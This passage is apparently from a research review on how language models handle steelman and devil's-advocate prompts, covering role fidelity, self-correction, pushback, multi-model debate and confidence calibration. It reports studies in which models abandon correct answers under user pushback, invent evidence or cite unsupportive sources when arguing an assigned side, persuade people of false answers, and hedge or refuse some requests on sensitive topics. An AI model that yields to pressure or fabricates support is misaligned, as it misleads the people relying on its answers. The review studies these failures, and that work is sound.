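Dietrich concludes that a model's view of the facts overrides its assigned role, and that no prompt can remove this limit for the charitable role. He also argues that the charitable role is more fragile than the critical one, because on statements rated −1 the critic kept its role in 78% of texts and the charitable advocate in none. But a weak statement is easy to criticize, so the fair comparison is with the critic at +1, where the rating goes against the critic too. There the critic kept its role in none of 32 texts.

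The study's main weakness is that the advocate that wrote each text also rated the statement. A model that stops arguing charitably will tend both to write a critical text and to give the statement a low score. Grouping the texts by that score then puts the failures in one row, whether or not the statements are true. The 0% at −1 shows that the score and the text agree. Someone other than the advocate would have to rate the statements to show that false ones cause the role to fail.

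A simpler explanation for the 10% figure is that the baseline prompt told the model that the fact-check always takes precedence, so a model that dropped the charitable reading of a contradicted statement was following its instructions. The revised prompt removed that rule but still told the model to acknowledge verified contradictions honestly in its score.

Another problem is that Mistral Large classified its own writing. Dietrich chose it as the classifier because it was not one of the original advocates, but later added it as a charitable advocate. It had also compiled the fact-check report. By its own classification, it stayed in the role in 67% of English texts, compared with 39% for Claude. It may be better at the role, but a different classifier or human readers would have to confirm that.

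### Why the results differ

In Pradhan and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 argued for any side, while in Dietrich's, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could barely stay charitable. The change of version probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

Some of it probably comes from the questions. A fact-check can refute the claim that electric vehicles are already carbon-neutral, but not the view that asking about a friend's rent is rude. Dietrich's own results fit this explanation poorly, however. Under the revised prompt, Claude kept the charitable role in 18% of texts about ideologically charged positions and in about half of those about economic policy or disputed evidence. If contested values made a role easier to keep, the rate should have been higher for the ideological texts. The categories don't separate values from facts cleanly, though, because many of the ideological statements contain factual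 claims, such as that requiring photo ID for voting creates no meaningful barriers for minorities.

The rest of the prompt probably matters more. Pradhan and colleagues' advocacy prompt contained only the question, the view and a request for the best argument. Dietrich's prompt contained a scoring scale, a report on the statement's errors and a request for a generous assessment. That is a different task from writing a one-sided case, because a model can assess a statement generously and still conclude that it is wrong.

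Models can also argue for plainly false answers when the prompt doesn't prevent it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability. They included no fact-check and explicitly allowed it to state falsehoods. Its arguments usually persuaded people, even when the assigned answer was wrong. None of these studies directly tested the effect of a fact-check by giving a model the same false statements and steelman prompt with and without one.

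A steelman prompt in an empty chat is close to Pradhan and colleagues' set-up, so high fidelity is the safer expectation. A devil's-advocate prompt often comes after the model has laid out the evidence for the other side. That is a little closer to Dietrich's set-up, and the model may be more likely to concede.

### What a commissioned argument is worth as evidence

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a factual claim is true, asks a model for the strongest case for it, and gets a strong one. Let $T$ mean that the claim is true, $F$ that it is false and $S$ that the model produces a strong case. Bayes' rule gives $P(T \mid S) = P(S \mid T)\,P(T)/P(S)$, and the same with $F$ in place of $T$. Dividing the two equations cancels $P(S)$:

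$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(F \mid S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid F)}$$

The posterior odds are the odds that a claim is true once the reader has seen the model's case for it. They equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the model would produce a strong case for a true claim and for a false one. If the model argues equally well for true and false claims, the ratio is 1 and the reader's odds should stay the same, however good the argument is.

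Say the reader starts at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. With a ratio of 1, the right probability afterwards is still 30%. A reader who treats the ratio as 4 arrives at odds of 12 to 7, or about 63%. If 30% was well calibrated, the expected Brier score for staying there is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Moving to 63% adds the squared error in the probability:

$$(0.63 - 0.30)^2 + 0.21 \approx 0.32$$

That is worse than the 0.25 the reader would get by saying 50% to everything.

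A ratio of 4 can be a reasonable guess when someone volunteers an argument, because people mostly argue for what they believe, and often believe it because the evidence was good. With a steelman prompt, the user picks the side before anyone has looked at the evidence, so that reason for trusting a strong argument no longer applies.

Jones and colleagues' experiments roughly measure the real ratio. Their advisors argued for assigned answers, some true and some false, to people who had initially given the opposite answer. Persuading the person can serve as a proxy for making a strong case.

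| Advisor and questions | Success, true answers | Success, false answers | Ratio | A prior of 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, questions people were least sure about | 76% | 82% | 0.93 | 28% |
| GPT-5, questions people were confident about | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 35% |
| GPT-4.5, first conversation, confident questions | 84% | 57% | 1.47 | 39% |
| Human advisors, confident questions | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 46% |

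No ratio in the table is close to 4. For the two models, only the first-conversation result differs clearly from 1. Human advisors had the highest ratio, although the experiment was too small to show that they differ from GPT-5. Their ratio was even higher, at 74% to 26%, when they had to argue against their own first answer. People seem to have trouble making a good case for something false that they don't believe, which makes their success more informative.

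These figures are only a proxy, since they depend on how easily people were persuaded as well as on the quality of the case. The models were also allowed to lie. A good-faith steelman should contain fewer fabrications, which could raise the ratio because false claims have less honest evidence to support them.

Training for even-handedness works in the other direction. Phan and colleagues trained a small model to treat paired political topics alike, and its symmetry score rose from 21% to 62%. Users may want this symmetry on questions of value, but if it spread to factual claims, it would push the ratio toward 1.

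### Checkable facts and failed cases

A reader can still learn something from the facts in an argument a model was told to make, provided they check both those facts and what the argument leaves out. How strongly each fact supports the claim depends on how likely the model would have been to find such a fact if the claim were false. The Sahara does cover nine million square kilometres, but a model would cite that figure whether or not a larger desert existed, so it is barely evidence that the Sahara is the largest. A ranking of deserts by area that included Antarctica would settle whether it is.

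A model's failure to make a strong case can be much more informative than its success. Suppose it produces a strong case for 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones. A strong case then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, which raises a reader's probability for the claim from 30% to only 34%. Weak cases are uncommon under these assumptions, but their ratio of 5/20, or 0.25, would lower the same reader's probability from 30% to about 10%.

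This gives a user a reason not to want the model to stay perfectly in role. A prompt that demands full conviction, rather than letting the model report that it found no good case, removes the signal. Some of GPT-4.5's advisors had trouble defending false answers coherently, and in places the model conceded to the person it was meant to persuade. Before the GPT-5 experiment, Jones and colleagues dropped the six questions that had most often led to such concessions. That made sense for a study of persuasion, but it may have removed some of the cases where failure would have been most informative.

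The models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested hedged and refused more when asked for the case against a position, especially on sensitive topics. That probably reflects how companies train them more than which side has the better evidence. A model's refusal to argue a side is therefore weaker evidence against that side than an attempt that produces little factual support.

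## Whether the prompts bring out overlooked evidence

A steelman or devil's-advocate prompt brings out overlooked evidence if it produces a statement that is true, absent from the model's plain answer, and relevant, meaning that it should change a careful reader's probability for the conclusion. Suppose a model wrongly answers that the Sahara is the largest desert, and the user tells it to argue against that answer. The model replies that the Sahara's edges move with the rainfall, which is true but irrelevant, because they move too little to change the ranking. It then says that the Gobi is bigger, but the Gobi is much smaller. It adds that the Sahara is a hot desert, which its original answer already noted. Its last point, that Antarctica gets so little snow that it counts as a larger desert, is the only one that meets all three conditions.

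This reply contains four arguments, but only the one about Antarctica brings up overlooked evidence. Without that argument, the reply would still contain three, so a longer list of objections doesn't show that a prompt worked. A user also needs to know what the prompt does when the first answer is right, because a model can object to a right answer as fluently as to a wrong one.

### "Could you be wrong?"

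In July 2025, Hills followed up ChatGPT-4o's answers with the question "could you be wrong?" The clearest success concerned choice overload, the idea that people with too many options choose less often or are less happy with their choice. The model's first answer explained the effect, described a famous experiment in which shoppers bought more jam when they had fewer flavours to choose from, and listed conditions in which more choice can be good. It left out doubts about whether the effect is real. Hills cites a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of "virtually zero".

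After the follow-up question, the model brought up failed replications, publication bias and critical meta-analyses. This information meets all three conditions because it is true, was missing from the first answer and should make a reader less confident in the effect. But in the reply that Hills prints, the model mentions meta-analyses only in general terms and still calls the effect real under certain conditions. A reader would have to look up the research to learn how small the average effect was.

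Another case used a medical test by Griot and colleagues about the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist. ChatGPT-4o picked the patient most at risk of a Glianorex disorder, although one of the options was "I don't know or cannot answer". It didn't point out that the disorder appears to be fictional until it was asked "could you be wrong?" It also recognised that a disease Hills had made up was fictional, so it probably wasn't just remembering the published test. Hills doesn't report how often the model then changed its answer to "I don't know".

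Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. These are demonstrations without accuracy rates, and Hills chose cases where the first answer had a known flaw, with no control group of right answers. ChatGPT-4o began its replies by agreeing that it could be wrong, but it could just as easily have done so after a right answer. If a model agrees every time, its agreement doesn't help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

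Hills also suggests repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms. With a moral dilemma, this eventually led the model to name omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. Earlier researchers had found this bias in models' answers to such dilemmas. But the model also named many other biases, and an ordinary user, unlike Hills, would not know which one to look for.

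### What rethinking does to right answers

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, provide the comparison that Hills's demonstrations lack. They had five models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without any outside information. On the harder reasoning and knowledge questions, the models wrote an explicit critique before revising. The table shows the share of each model's right answers that became wrong and the share of its wrong answers that became right, calculated from their results.

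| Model and task | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 0% | 74% | +18.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open-ended reasoning | 7% | 22% | +11.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 38% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 77% | 12% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 27% | 16% | +1.2 |

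On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost three-quarters of its right answers but still scored slightly higher, because only 11% of its first answers were right. That is hardly better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, so many of the right answers it lost were probably lucky guesses. Neither gain on that test was statistically significant.

The general rule is simple. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $l$ the share of right answers that the model loses, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

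$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,l$$

which is positive only when

$$\frac{r}{l} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The more accurate a model already is, the better its objections have to be to improve its answers. A model that starts at 50% accuracy becomes more accurate whenever the share of its wrong answers that it corrects is larger than the share of its right answers that it loses. At 79%, the average accuracy in Michael and colleagues' tests, the first share has to be almost four times the second.

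In the logic-formula task, models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Finding a solution is hard but checking one is easy, so a model that reconsiders its answer can test whether it is right. Across the individual reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues also found that the gain from rethinking had a correlation of 0.65 with how easily a model could verify an answer, as rated by two other models. Most questions that people bring to a steelman prompt are much harder to verify than a formula.

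Where answers are hard to check, many objections are false. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials-science reasoning, examined why five models without extended reasoning changed their answers. Self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a model changed a right answer to a wrong one, the main cause was that it had found a problem that didn't exist. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, which fits the rule above, since the models had more right answers to lose on the easy questions.

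### When the objection comes from the user

A devil's-advocate prompt differs from private rethinking because the user asks for the objection, and the model may treat the request as a sign that the user disagrees. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the effect of pushback from the effect of answering again by replaying each conversation twice, once with a line of pushback from the user and once without it. In one set of questions, the model had to track two counters through many rounds of updates and decide whether one ended above a threshold, so every answer was either right or wrong.

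Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. Without pushback, 15% of its replies included written working. With most of the polite forms of pushback, 70% to 91% did, and roughly nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Sonnet gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. In the same situation, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When Haiku wrote no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

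The new calculation is the overlooked evidence here, and none of it was in the user's line. A changed answer alone doesn't show that a model has found new evidence, so a user should look for the calculation behind it. However, Huang and Zhang had switched off extended reasoning in both models, and a model that has already checked its answer at length may respond differently.

Pushback hurts small models more than larger ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. A follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found that the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Equal rates still reduce accuracy if the model starts out right more than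 half the time. *PARROT* (2025) describes a more favorable result from SycEval, a test on mathematical and medical questions, in which most changes under rebuttal were from wrong to right.

In all these experiments, a model might be reacting to the user's disagreement or to the content of the objection. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of content with as little social pressure as possible. They told seven models to argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, which amounts to a steelman prompt for a false view. In a new conversation, each model answered the question normally. If the model answered correctly, the researchers then showed it the argument for the wrong option, without claiming that the user believed it.

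GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its right answers. The most stable model, Qwen3.5 35B, abandoned 17.5%, and the least stable, Llama 3.1 8B, abandoned 97.3%. Lengthening the arguments from one sentence to ten raised their average success rate only from 48.4% to 50.2%. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, it abandoned 30.4% of its right answers. That is a concern for devil's-advocate prompts, where the model's own counter-argument stays in the conversation.

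The rate also varied by subject, averaging 20.9% across models for elementary mathematics and 80.8% for moral disputes, where a wrong option is easier to defend and harder to rule out. Nikeghbal and colleagues had also switched reasoning off. They didn't test whether arguments for the right option would correct wrong answers, so their figures measure only the harm that a good argument for a wrong option can do.

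### How often the minority is right

People often use a devil's advocate hoping that a neglected view will turn out to be right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the minority is right when models disagree. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions separately, debated for two rounds and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

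The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all the questions. Someone who could tell exactly when to side with the dissenter would gain

$$\frac{175}{1754} \approx 10.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

and reach 84.3%. Siding with the dissenter every time would also gain those 175 answers, but it would give up the majority's answer on the other 511 split questions. If the majority was right on all of those, the net effect is

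$$\frac{175-511}{1754} \approx -19.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

and accuracy falls to about 55%. He and colleagues make that assumption, which probably overstates the loss, because both sides can be wrong when a question has more than two possible answers.

The pronoun puzzles in their set avoid this problem because they have only two options. The dissenter was right on 21 of 150 split questions, so always siding with it would gain 21 answers and lose 129, a net loss of 32.5 points over all 332 puzzles. But how much weight to give a dissenter depends heavily on the kind of question. On commonsense questions, the dissenter was right in 54 of 115 splits, so always siding with it would lose at most seven answers on balance, and might gain some if both sides were sometimes wrong.

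Reading the arguments didn't reliably show which dissenters to trust. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the full debates and decide whether to overturn the majority. It made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A simple statistical classifier raised accuracy by 1.7 points, with 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones. Its most useful inputs were counts of how often the models had endorsed each side's reasoning, and it still gained 1.4 points without GPT-4o's ratings of argument quality. The 1.7-point gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the classifier's cut-offs on the same questions they used to measure the gain. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might judge the debates better.

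The 25.5% figure applies only to spontaneous dissent. The three models had different instructions, such as to be rigorous or to challenge conventional thinking, but each voted for the answer it had reached. A devil's-advocate prompt produces a dissenter on every question, including those where all three models would have agreed on the right answer. An assigned dissenter should therefore be right less than a quarter of the time, unless the models are usually wrong when they agree. Nemeth's distinction between assigned and sincere dissent matters statistically as well as socially, because only sincere disagreement provides some evidence that the question is difficult.

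### Majority pressure among models

Even when a dissenting model has the right answer, the others may not adopt it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had groups of models solve logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. The models debated one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

Models that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. After starting in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.6%. A model that never left the majority would score 100% and 0% on these two measures, and Flash-Lite came close to that.

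Groups rarely overturned a wrong consensus, but doing so had the strongest association with their final accuracy. The voting rule partly explains this. In a group of three, a model that switches to the right answer changes the result if two models were wrong, but not if it was the only one. Debate raised accuracy from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters and from 3% to 36% on those with eight, although some of the gain may have come from a stronger model that broke ties. The models can also check answers to these puzzles step by step, and rethinking worked best on such problems in Stav and colleagues' experiments.

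A majority can change a model's answer without giving reasons. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open-weight models the answers of six simulated peers, without explanations. The models gave up 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. When all six gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them.

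Their baseline exaggerates the difference. In the split group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer was already ahead. One of the models, Qwen2.5 7B, followed unanimous peers almost completely in both directions, losing 95.5% of its right answers when they were wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were right. Yet the harm looks more than twice as large as the benefit, because the split group had already led the model to correct more than half of its wrong answers.

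Asking the models to reflect on the conversation before giving a final answer didn't solve the problem. It made them less likely to change their answers, even when the change would have been an improvement. A general instruction to reconsider can thus make a model more or less likely to change its answer without helping it judge the evidence.

### Invented facts and misplaced citations

An argument for an assigned side can also fail the first condition, truth, if the model invents evidence. A model that finds little real support for a view can write a weak case or make something up, and asking for the strongest case may encourage fabrication.

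*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) includes a way to detect invented evidence in arguments written for a persuasion game about a criminal case. The auditing prompt contains the arguments, a numbered list of the real evidence, and instructions to identify every specific new fact, such as a named person, document, date or quantity, that the persuader presents as part of the record but is missing from the list. This includes invented witnesses but not strained interpretations of real documents. The method needs a complete record of the evidence, which is available for a mock case but not for an open question about history or medicine.

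For open questions, a user mostly has to rely on citations, and these are often wrong even when the model hasn't been assigned a side. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) checked 5,140 legal citations in ordinary answers from 15 models. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real legal provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to one that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% right and the weakest model 23.1%. These rates don't show whether assigning a side makes citations worse. An experimenter could test this by asking a model the same questions with a plain prompt and with a steelman prompt, then checking every citation in both sets of answers.

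The Colombian results show that such a check has to include reading each source. Non-existent provisions made up only about 3% of the bad citations, so a reader who just confirmed that each source existed would have missed almost all of the errors.

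## How alternatives and counter-arguments change a model's stated confidence

A rival answer or an objection can change a model's stated confidence even when the model keeps its first answer. Some prompts make a model list rival answers and rate them without arguing for any, while two-sided and devil's-advocate prompts make it write arguments. Rating rival answers has usually improved calibration on questions with known answers. Writing arguments has helped much less, at least for forecasts.

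### Several guesses instead of one

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested a prompt inspired by psychological research on considering the opposite. The prompt told a model to give its two or four best guesses, with a probability for each. The researchers counted the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer, then compared the model's calibration with its calibration when prompted for a single guess.

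They tested five models on TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the ECE for two of the models.

| Model and questions | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |
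| Claude 2, TriviaQA | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2, SciQ | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2, TruthfulQA | 0.345 | 0.359 | 0.274 |

On SciQ, asking for four guesses cut the ECE by about three-quarters. On TriviaQA, where both models were already well calibrated, it didn't help. The gains probably come from making competing answers share 100%. A model that gives its second guess 30% can give its first at most 70%, a limit that doesn't apply when it makes only one guess.

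Much of this improvement may simply reflect lower confidence across all answers. Tian and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities from each prompt by a single factor fitted to the data, which removes most general overconfidence. After that adjustment, GPT-4's Brier score on SciQ was worse with four guesses (0.185) than with one (0.165), as was Claude 2's (0.216 versus 0.201). Changes in accuracy may explain part of the difference, but these scores show no sign that extra guesses made either model's confidence a better guide to which answers were right. GPT-3.5's adjusted score on TruthfulQA, however, improved from 0.322 to 0.284.

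Tian and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step and give a single answer, then asked for its confidence in a second message. Its ECE on SciQ was 0.323, compared with 0.340 when it gave one answer without reasoning and 0.130 when it listed four answers without reasoning. Writing out the case for one answer thus did little to improve the model's calibration, as Koriat and colleagues had found with their volunteers.

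### Rating each rival separately

Listing guesses improves calibration less reliably in newer models. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, tested a ten-guess version of the prompt on six of them. In three, it had a higher ECE than a single rating of the model's answer. The comparison isn't exact, because the single rating came from the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rather than a stated number.

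Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model that writes all its guesses together can make the probabilities add up by simple arithmetic, which hides how readily it would have accepted each guess on its own. In their example, a model that knows little about the actor Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in another conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, meaning that a model becomes more confident in a claim because the claim appears in its prompt.

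Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), estimates the suggestibility and corrects for it. A distractor is a plausible rival answer. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The model answers the question and generates several rivals. Researchers who can see its token probabilities search for the most probable distinct answers, and others simply ask it for a list.
2. In separate prompts, the model rates how likely each answer is to be right, without seeing the others.
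3. A small classifier judges which answers imply or contradict one another. Rivals that repeat each other get less weight, as do rivals that are compatible with the first answer.
4. The researcher divides the first answer's rating by the weighted total of all the ratings. If the total is below 1, the rating stays as it is.

Suppose a model answers that the Sahara is the world's largest desert and rates that answer at 0.9. In separate prompts it rates Antarctica at 0.6 and the Gobi at 0.5. The ratings add up to 2.0, although only one of the answers can be right. The corrected confidence in the Sahara is

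$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5} = 0.45$$

and the same division gives 0.30 for Antarctica and 0.25 for the Gobi.

The division rests on an assumption about suggestibility. Let $f(c)$ be the model's rating of answer $c$ and $g(c)$ its underlying confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that suggestibility inflates every answer to a question by about the same factor $\beta$, so that $f(c) = \beta\,g(c)$. If the answers exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, the underlying confidences add up to 1, and therefore

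$$\sum_c f(c) = \beta\sum_c g(c) = \beta$$

In the example, the total of 2.0 is an estimate of $\beta$. Each rating is about twice what it should be.

Duplicate answers would distort this estimate. If the list also contained "the Antarctic polar desert", rated at 0.6, the unweighted total would rise to 2.6 and confidence in the Sahara would fall to 0.35, even though the list contained no new alternative. The classifier prevents this by giving each of the two Antarctic answers half weight, which returns the total to 2.0.

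The full method then averages the corrected rating with a measure of consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer in separate attempts at the question. If it named the Sahara in three out of five attempts, its final confidence would be the average of 0.45 and 0.60, or about 0.53. The two measures can differ a great deal. In a test of Qwen3-8B, the answer the model was most likely to generate was also its highest-rated answer on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

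Unlike a blanket cut, dividing by the total can lower equally confident answers by different amounts. Suppose the model also rates its answer to another question at 0.9, but gives the alternatives only 0.06 and 0.04. The total is 1.0, so the confidence stays at 0.9. The cut is large only when the model also gives other answers high confidence, which is useful if it tends to get those questions wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the total was higher on average when Qwen3-8B's answer was wrong, although it was close to zero for some wrong answers.

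### How much the division helps

The table shows the effect of the division alone and of the full method. TriviaQA is too easy for large models, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested them on SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions.

| Model and questions | ECE: single rating | ECE: after division | ECE: full DINCO | AUROC: single rating | AUROC: after division | AUROC: full DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
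| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.762 |

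The division lowered the ECE of all six models and raised their AUROC, so it also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The full method, DINCO, had an ECE that averaged 0.077 lower on TriviaQA and 0.092 lower on SimpleQA than the strongest competing method overall, which used the probability that the model assigned to the text of its answer. With Qwen3-8B, asking the same question 100 times gave worse calibration than DINCO with five repeated answers and five rivals.

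The method also improved calibration on longer text. When Qwen3-8B wrote short biographies, the ECE of its confidence in individual claims fell from 0.433 to 0.076.

Discounting duplicates was essential. Without it, the division made calibration worse, raising Qwen3-8B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.240 to 0.358. A person who asks a chatbot for ten rival answers, rates them and divides by the total could easily make this mistake, because long lists tend to repeat the same answer in different words.

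Ordinary users also can't see token probabilities. The version that doesn't use them gave GPT-4.1 an ECE of 0.161, still better than the 0.220 from repeated answers alone. But its AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.750 for repeated answers, and its Brier score was 0.251, about what it would have scored by stating 50% every time. The correction brought GPT-4.1's average confidence closer to its accuracy but was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, with a Brier score of 0.199.

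The division can lower a rating but never raise it, so it can't correct a model that is underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in ConfidenceBench. It also can't correct a firm misconception, which is the kind of error people want a devil's advocate to expose. If a model rated the Sahara at 0.95 and Antarctica at 0.05, the total would be 1.0 and the wrong answer would keep its 0.95.

### Why the ratings exceed 100%

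Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how far models' total confidence in competing answers exceeds 100%. They used questions with four options, only one of them right, and asked six open-weight models about each option separately. They collected confidence as a percentage, as a phrase such as "somewhat high" or from token probabilities. Depending on the method, the four ratings totalled between 135% and 243% on average when each option was presented as the user's suggestion, and between 198% and 315% when it was presented as the model's own answer.

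Because one option in four is right, confidence should average 25% per option. For answers presented as the model's own, it averaged roughly 50% to 79%. These averages are partly artificial because the researchers attributed each option to the model in a separate conversation, including options it would never have picked. But the same bias also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions. GPT-5.2 showed it too, stating percentages 11 points higher for answers presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it.

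They also compared the models with their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and found the base versions much better calibrated. Instruction training raised the ECE of the models' token probabilities by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. The excess confidence that DINCO corrects therefore seems to come mostly from instruction training.

The bias toward the model's own answers affects how a user should collect the ratings. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's prompts present every answer, including the model's own, as a "candidate answer" in a new message. A user who asks "How sure are you of your answer?" and then "How likely is it to be Antarctica?" inflates only the first rating. Suppose the 0.9 for the Sahara includes the 18-point boost that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on average for stated percentages. The comparable rating is then 0.72,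 and

$$\frac{0.72}{0.72 + 0.6 + 0.5} \approx 0.40$$

rather than 0.45.

### When someone else supplies the rivals

The user can also supply the alternative answers, as in a multiple-choice question. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, once as open questions and once with four options. With the options, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037, a much larger drop than DINCO achieved in most models.

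But one of the options was always the right answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level on the open questions, its average confidence there was about 80%. With the options, its average confidence must have been between 70% and 77%, because ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On that assumption, confidence fell by roughly 3 to 10 points while accuracy rose by 38, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the extra right answers. Smaller models also gained accuracy but stayed badly overconfident. GPT-4o-mini got 47% right with the options, and its ECE was still 0.320.

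The options also led GPT-4o to switch from the right answer to a wrong one on 137 questions, compared with 1,569 switches from a wrong answer to the right one. The balance would be much less favourable without a guarantee that the right answer is on the list, which a user who needs to ask the question can't normally give.

### Arguing for every option

In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) had a model write one argument for and one against each possible answer, then choose the answer with the strongest case. In a variant, the model wrote down the assumptions under which each answer would be right and ranked them by plausibility. The study measured performance rather than stated confidence, so its results show only whether the arguments helped a model choose.

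In tests of nine models on nine tasks, at least one of the two argument prompts beat both a plain prompt and a step-by-step reasoning prompt in 38 of the 81 model-task combinations. This is about what chance would produce, because an argument prompt would come first about half the time if all four prompts were equally good.

The average scores are more favourable, but mainly for small models. Compared with the plain prompt, the argument prompts raised average scores by 4.7 percentage points for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, 4.9 points for those with 7 or 8 billion, and only 0.5 points for the largest. Even the gains in small models are partly doubtful, because both Gemma models scored exactly 0% on a test of gender bias with the plain prompt, which looks more like a failure to follow the answer format than a lack of reasoning.

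More capable models sometimes became less accurate. When Llama 3 70B argued for and against each option on commonsense questions, its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.3%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions fell from 66.1% to 56.4%. Its score on the free-form version rose from 66.2% to 91.9%, but GPT-4o-mini also graded those answers.

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that a larger model can write a convincing argument for a wrong option, which makes the right one harder to pick out, while a small model's bad arguments are easier to recognise. Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiments with arguments for wrong options support the claim about larger models.

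### Pros, cons and premortems in forecasting

Forecasts are closer to what many people use steelman and devil's-advocate prompts for, because nobody knows the answer yet and there are usually reasons on both sides. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024, after the models' training data ended.

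The table shows the prompts most relevant here. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement. The last column shows the forecasts' average distance from 50%, which was 13.4 points with the plain prompt.

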